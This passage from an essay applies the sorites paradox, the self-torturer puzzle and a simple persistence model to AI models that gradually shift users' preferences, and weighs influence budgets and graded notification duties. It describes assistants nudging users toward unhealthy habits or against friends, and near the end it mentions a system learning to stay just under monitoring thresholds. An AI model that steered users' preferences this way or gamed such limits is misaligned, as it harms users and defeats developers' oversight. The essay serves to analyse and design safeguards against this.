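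Diana Raffman argues that there are several equally permissible places to stop applying a vague word. We have to stop calling Alice "unchanged" somewhere, but no single place is the correct one. A developer could therefore set a limit at 15 or 20 points without proving that it marks a real boundary, and the objection that the limit is arbitrary would be much weaker.

A few philosophers, including Unger and Wheeler in 1979, have instead accepted the paradox and argued that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. If "changed" were such a word, nobody would ever change. That wouldn't help Alice's developers much, because her score would still have fallen by 50 points. We could stop using the word and write rules about the score.

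### Steps that each seem worth taking

Someone who knows all the figures can still have trouble deciding when to stop. *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, by the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), describes a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, so close together that he can't feel the difference between one and the next. Once a week he may try out all the settings, and then he must either stay where he is or go up by one. He receives $10,000 for each increase, but he can never go back down.

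He always has a reason to take the next step, because it brings him $10,000 and feels no worse. But by setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to be rid of the device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) writes his preferences as a loop, in which "<" means "is less preferred than":

setting 0 < setting 1 < … < setting 999 < setting 1,000 < setting 0

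Quinn thought most of us are like this man, because one more bite gives us pleasure and won't make us look fatter, but many bites will. Alice's soothing messages worked in much the same way. Each brought her relief and had a downside too small to notice.

Alice's position is worse than the man's in one respect. His preferences never change, and every week he can remind himself how much he hates the high settings. Alice can't briefly return to the preferences she had in January, and each step also weakens the concern that would have led her to stop.

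Philosophers disagree about where the self-torturer goes wrong. The blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) argues that a step can make his pain worse even if he can't feel the difference, so at least one step must do him more harm than the money makes up for. If he would pay $10 million to escape the effect of a thousand steps, and the harms simply add up, each step does him at least $10,000 worth of harm on average. Joe Rachiele objected in the comments that Quinn's self-torturer doesn't care about differences he could never detect, so this argument replaces his preferences instead of explaining how he should act on them. The argument fits Alice's case better, because the effect of burgers on her arteries doesn't depend on what she can feel.

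Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. Michael Bratman adds that a rational planner considers how she will see things at the end, and that someone who keeps revising her plan by one step will regret it. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) objects that this doesn't explain what is wrong with a man who never makes a plan. He breaks no resolution on his way to setting 1,000, but he has surely made a mistake.

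Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that the self-torturer's mistake lies in the whole series of choices. He wants to live without too much pain, and no particular refusal to advance is necessary for that, just as an author can finish a book without having worked on any particular afternoon. He may therefore be irrational in never stopping, even if no single step was irrational. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that such cases may just be instances of the sorites paradox, which would give us no reason to revise the standard theory of rational choice. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that each advance satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that he sometimes ought to stay put anyway.

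White thinks that Tenenbaum and Raffman don't explain when a person may turn down a step that looks better. He proposes that the man may go up a setting only if that step could have belonged to a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not the man made one. The man should therefore compare the next setting with all the earlier ones, including 0. If neighbouring settings are too close to rank, he can use Erik Carlson's method and compare settings 0, 50, 100 and so on. If 300 is better than every earlier setting on this list, and every later setting is worse than some setting before it, he should stop at 300.

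We can apply this to Alice by comparing how she was in April, July and October with how she was in January. But White's rule applies only to people who were able to plan, and Alice wasn't, because she didn't know what her assistant was doing. The assistant's developers were in a better position to ask whether anyone would have planned a year like hers.

### Agreeing to each step

The developers might say that Alice agreed to everything that happened, because she welcomed every soothing message. She consented to the whole change only if agreeing to each step counts as agreeing to where the steps lead.

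Someone can agree to each of a series of changes without being willing to agree to them all at once. Suppose Alex owns a computer of type C and has $100. He prefers type A to type B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. He pays to exchange C for B, then B for A, then A for C. He now has the computer he started with and $97. If someone had offered him all three trades together at the start, he would have refused to pay $3 for nothing.

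The self-torturer would also refuse an offer to go straight from 0 to 1,000 in any week of the experiment. He has tried every setting, so he knows what he would be refusing. But he is only asked about the next step, so we can learn from his answers that he prefers 301 to 300, but not whether he wants to be at 1,000.

It is fair to hold adults responsible for the foreseeable results of their choices when they can easily see how those choices add up and nobody is steering them towards the result. Someone who buys a coffee every day can't complain in December that she never agreed to spend $1,000 on coffee, because she could have checked her bank statement. But Alice had no similar record of how far her concern for her health had fallen, and the system choosing the next step gained from that fall.

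A person who agrees to each small change comes closer to agreeing to the total change if she knows the direction, can see how far she has come and can still turn back. Daniel met these conditions when he taught himself to love jazz, even if no single concert made a noticeable difference. An assistant could create these conditions by asking about the total change as well as the next step. It would have to ask early, because Alice's standards may also change, eventually leading her to approve of the total.

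People also have ways to protect themselves from a series of tempting steps. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests for fast food was a similar attempt. Robert Nozick suggested letting one act stand for all the acts like it. If Alice treats tonight's burger as a decision about every burger this year, the harm no longer looks negligible. Both methods work only if she can recognise the series while she is in it.

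### How much of each step survives

Whether small steps take someone far depends on how quickly their effects fade. Suppose that each week an assistant shifts a preference by s points, and that a fraction r of the earlier shift survives from one week to the next. If xₙ is the total shift after n weeks, then

xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ + s.

Starting from zero, and as long as r is below 1, this gives

xₙ = s(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

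As the weeks go by, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches s/(1 − r). At that level, the amount that fades each week equals the amount the assistant adds. With no fading, r is 1 and the total is n·s. The table shows the totals when s is 1 point.

| Fraction that survives each week | Total after 4 weeks | Total after 52 weeks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 10 |
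| 0.99 | 3.9 | 40.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 52.0 | None |

Persistence can therefore matter more than the size of a step. If r is 0.5, doubling the weekly step raises the limit from 2 points to 4. Raising r to 0.9 instead raises the limit to 10. A developer who checks only how much each conversation moves people could approve an assistant whose effects are tiny but hardly fade.

The table also shows why short experiments are a poor guide to long-term use. After four weeks, the totals for r = 0.9 and r = 1 differ by about half a point, which is too small for most studies to detect reliably, but after a year they differ by 42. Measuring the effect again after the influence stops gives a better estimate of r. In the basic income study, about 60% of the effect of a favourable conversation about social media remained three weeks later, which implies an r of about 0.84. Weekly repetition could then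 build up to about six times the effect of one conversation, if every repetition worked as well as the first.

It probably wouldn't, because people get bored and those who are easiest to persuade change first. The model of Alice's Friday habit allowed for this by making each burger close a fifth of the remaining gap. That rule is hₙ₊₁ = 0.8hₙ + 0.2, which has the same form as the fading equation, with r = 0.8 and s = 0.2. The two processes look identical until she stops ordering. Then a shift that needed weekly renewal will fade, while a shift in the habit model will last.

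Steps can also get bigger if a person becomes more receptive to something as they move towards it. Each week's step might then be s plus 5% of the shift so far. With r at 0.97, the total shift each week would be 1.02 times the previous week's, plus s, and it would grow faster and faster until something else stopped it.

The direction of the changes matters as well. If the changes don't fade and each weekly step of 1 point is equally likely to go up or down, the person will typically end the year about 7 points (√52) from where she started. If every step goes the same way, she will end it 52 points away. An assistant that gains from a particular preference is therefore more dangerous than one that nudges people at random, even if its nudges are no bigger, because they will tend to go the same way.

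### Limits on speed and total influence

Kanwal and Tran combine their limits on the size and speed of a shift in a constraint called *bounded influence*. It uses the distance at time t between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, and under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at that time and d is some measure of distance. The system must then meet two conditions:

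- Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, where B is a budget for influence over the whole period
- Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

They describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula actually limits the distance from the baseline. Suppose δ_max is 5 points. An assistant that shifts Nadia by 5 points in one afternoon and then leaves her there complies. An assistant that shifts her by 1 point a week, with no fading, breaks the limit in the sixth week, although it never moved her quickly. For a preference measured by a single number, a real speed limit would restrict the change in the induced shift from one week to the next:

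|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| ≤ v.

The speed of change is worth limiting separately, because a slower change gives the person more time to notice it and object, but a speed limit alone would not have stopped the self-torturer from reaching setting 1,000.

Because the budget adds up the distance at every moment, a shift of 1 point that lasts 52 weeks uses as much of it as a shift of 52 points that lasts one week. This rightly penalises lasting influence. With a budget of 200 and weekly steps of 1 point, an assistant would run out in week 20 if nothing faded and in week 29 if r were 0.9. But even with r at 0.5, when the shift never exceeds 2 points, the budget would run out after about two years. If Nadia's assistant gave her a small, permanent liking for jazz, that alone would eventually use up any fixed budget. Developers would have to make the budget grow with time or let her exclude changes she has knowingly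 accepted.

Kanwal and Tran leave B, δ_max, the measure of distance and the baseline open, and acknowledge that choosing them involves value judgments. A company that profits from influence has a reason to set the limits high. Users could set their own, with wide limits for music and narrow ones for friendships, but most would probably keep the company's defaults. The measure of distance matters as much as the limits, because it determines how many points of musical taste equal one point of loyalty. If it weights them equally, an assistant could use its whole budget to turn Omar against his friend Karim.

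Any limit will also block some changes that people want. If a coaching app may shift Omar's preferences by no more than 5 points, it can't rid him of his craving for cigarettes. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education, which helps a little because a pupil may then change as much as she would have with the tutor. But software would still break the limit if it gave her a much greater love of mathematics than the tutor could. A 5-point limit would also allow a harmful shift of 4 points. Carroll and colleagues found that each of their eight objectives either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious, and a limit based only on size can have both faults.

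Limits on individual shifts can also miss an effect on a whole population. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant that moves each of them 1 point in favour of some policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody exceeds a limit of 5 points. But if people's scores are spread evenly and everyone above 50 votes for the policy, it gains about a million votes. Kanwal and Tran cite research on creative work in which AI improved individuals' work but made it less varied across the group. Nobody could have seen that loss of variety by looking at one person. They expect such cases to be harder to govern, because users also influence one another.

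A separate limit on the average shift would catch a push in one direction, since random shifts mostly cancel out in an average. It would also be easier to enforce. If one person's score typically varies by 10 points from month to month, nobody can detect a 1-point shift in that person. Comparing the changes in 10,000 users with those in 10,000 similar people without the assistant gives a standard error of about 10 × √(2/10,000) = 0.14 points, so a 1-point shift would be easy to detect. A regulator or another public body should probably set this limit, because one user can't decide on behalf of an electorate how far a company may shift it. Limits on individuals would still be necessary, because the average shift can be zero even when an assistant pushes half its users one way and half the other.

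### A single line or a graded duty

A developer could treat a limit as a single cutoff, so that the assistant does nothing special while it estimates the shift at below 20 points and stops influencing the user at 20. This rule is easy to check and applies to everyone in the same way. It also prevents developers from repeating the sorites argument with their own rule, by allowing 20.1 points because it is so close to 20, and then 20.2.

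However, a single line treats 19.9 and 20.1 points very differently when the estimate could easily be off by 5. It also gives the user no warning, so by the time anything happens she may have lost much of the concern that would have led her to object. And the harm may not begin at any particular point. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) maintains that our interest in avoiding pain is "merely graded" rather than vague, because less pain is always better and no level counts as little enough. If Alice's health is like this, there is no boundary to find, and it makes sense for the developers' duties to grow with the shift.

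A graded duty could have three stages. At 5 points, the assistant tells the user what seems to have changed. At 10, it shows her how she answered at the start and asks whether she wants to continue in this direction. At 20, it stops making suggestions that push her further that way, unless she clearly asked for the change beforehand. The table shows when the assistant would reach each stage if it added 1 point a week.

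| Fraction that survives each week | Notice at 5 points | Check at 10 points | Stop at 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | Never | Never |
| 0.9 | Week 7 | Never | Never |
| 0.99 | Week 6 | Week 11 | Week 23 |
| 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 | Week 20 |

Each stage still has a sharp threshold, but a mistake at the early stages does little harm. If Nadia's reading habits changed because she had a baby, she can dismiss an unnecessary notice in a few seconds. The developers can therefore set the first threshold low, where false alarms are common, and save the most intrusive response for shifts that few people would call trivial. The check also allows welcome changes that a fixed limit would block. Omar can approve in advance a large fall in his craving for cigarettes, while a much smaller fall in his loyalty to Karim would still prompt a question.

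The assistant should stop pushing, but it should not try to restore the user's old preferences. If it spent the next twenty weeks making Alice worry about her health again, it would be changing her a second time without asking her.

A graded duty also has weaknesses. People dismiss frequent notices without reading them, and asking about a preference can influence the answer. A system that benefits from influencing users might learn to keep everyone just below a threshold, at 4.9 points, or to move people in areas that nobody measures. The estimate for any one person also depends on a baseline that nobody can observe, so the notice should say that her preferences seem to have changed, without giving a cause.

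None of this gives a reason to choose 5, 10 and 20 rather than 6, 11 and 21. Raffman's account of vague words suggests that a number can be a reasonable limit without being the only reasonable one. But the developers should publish their numbers, and should choose them before they see how far their assistant shifts people's preferences. Otherwise they could raise the limits a little each time the assistant came close, and every increase would look too small to matter.
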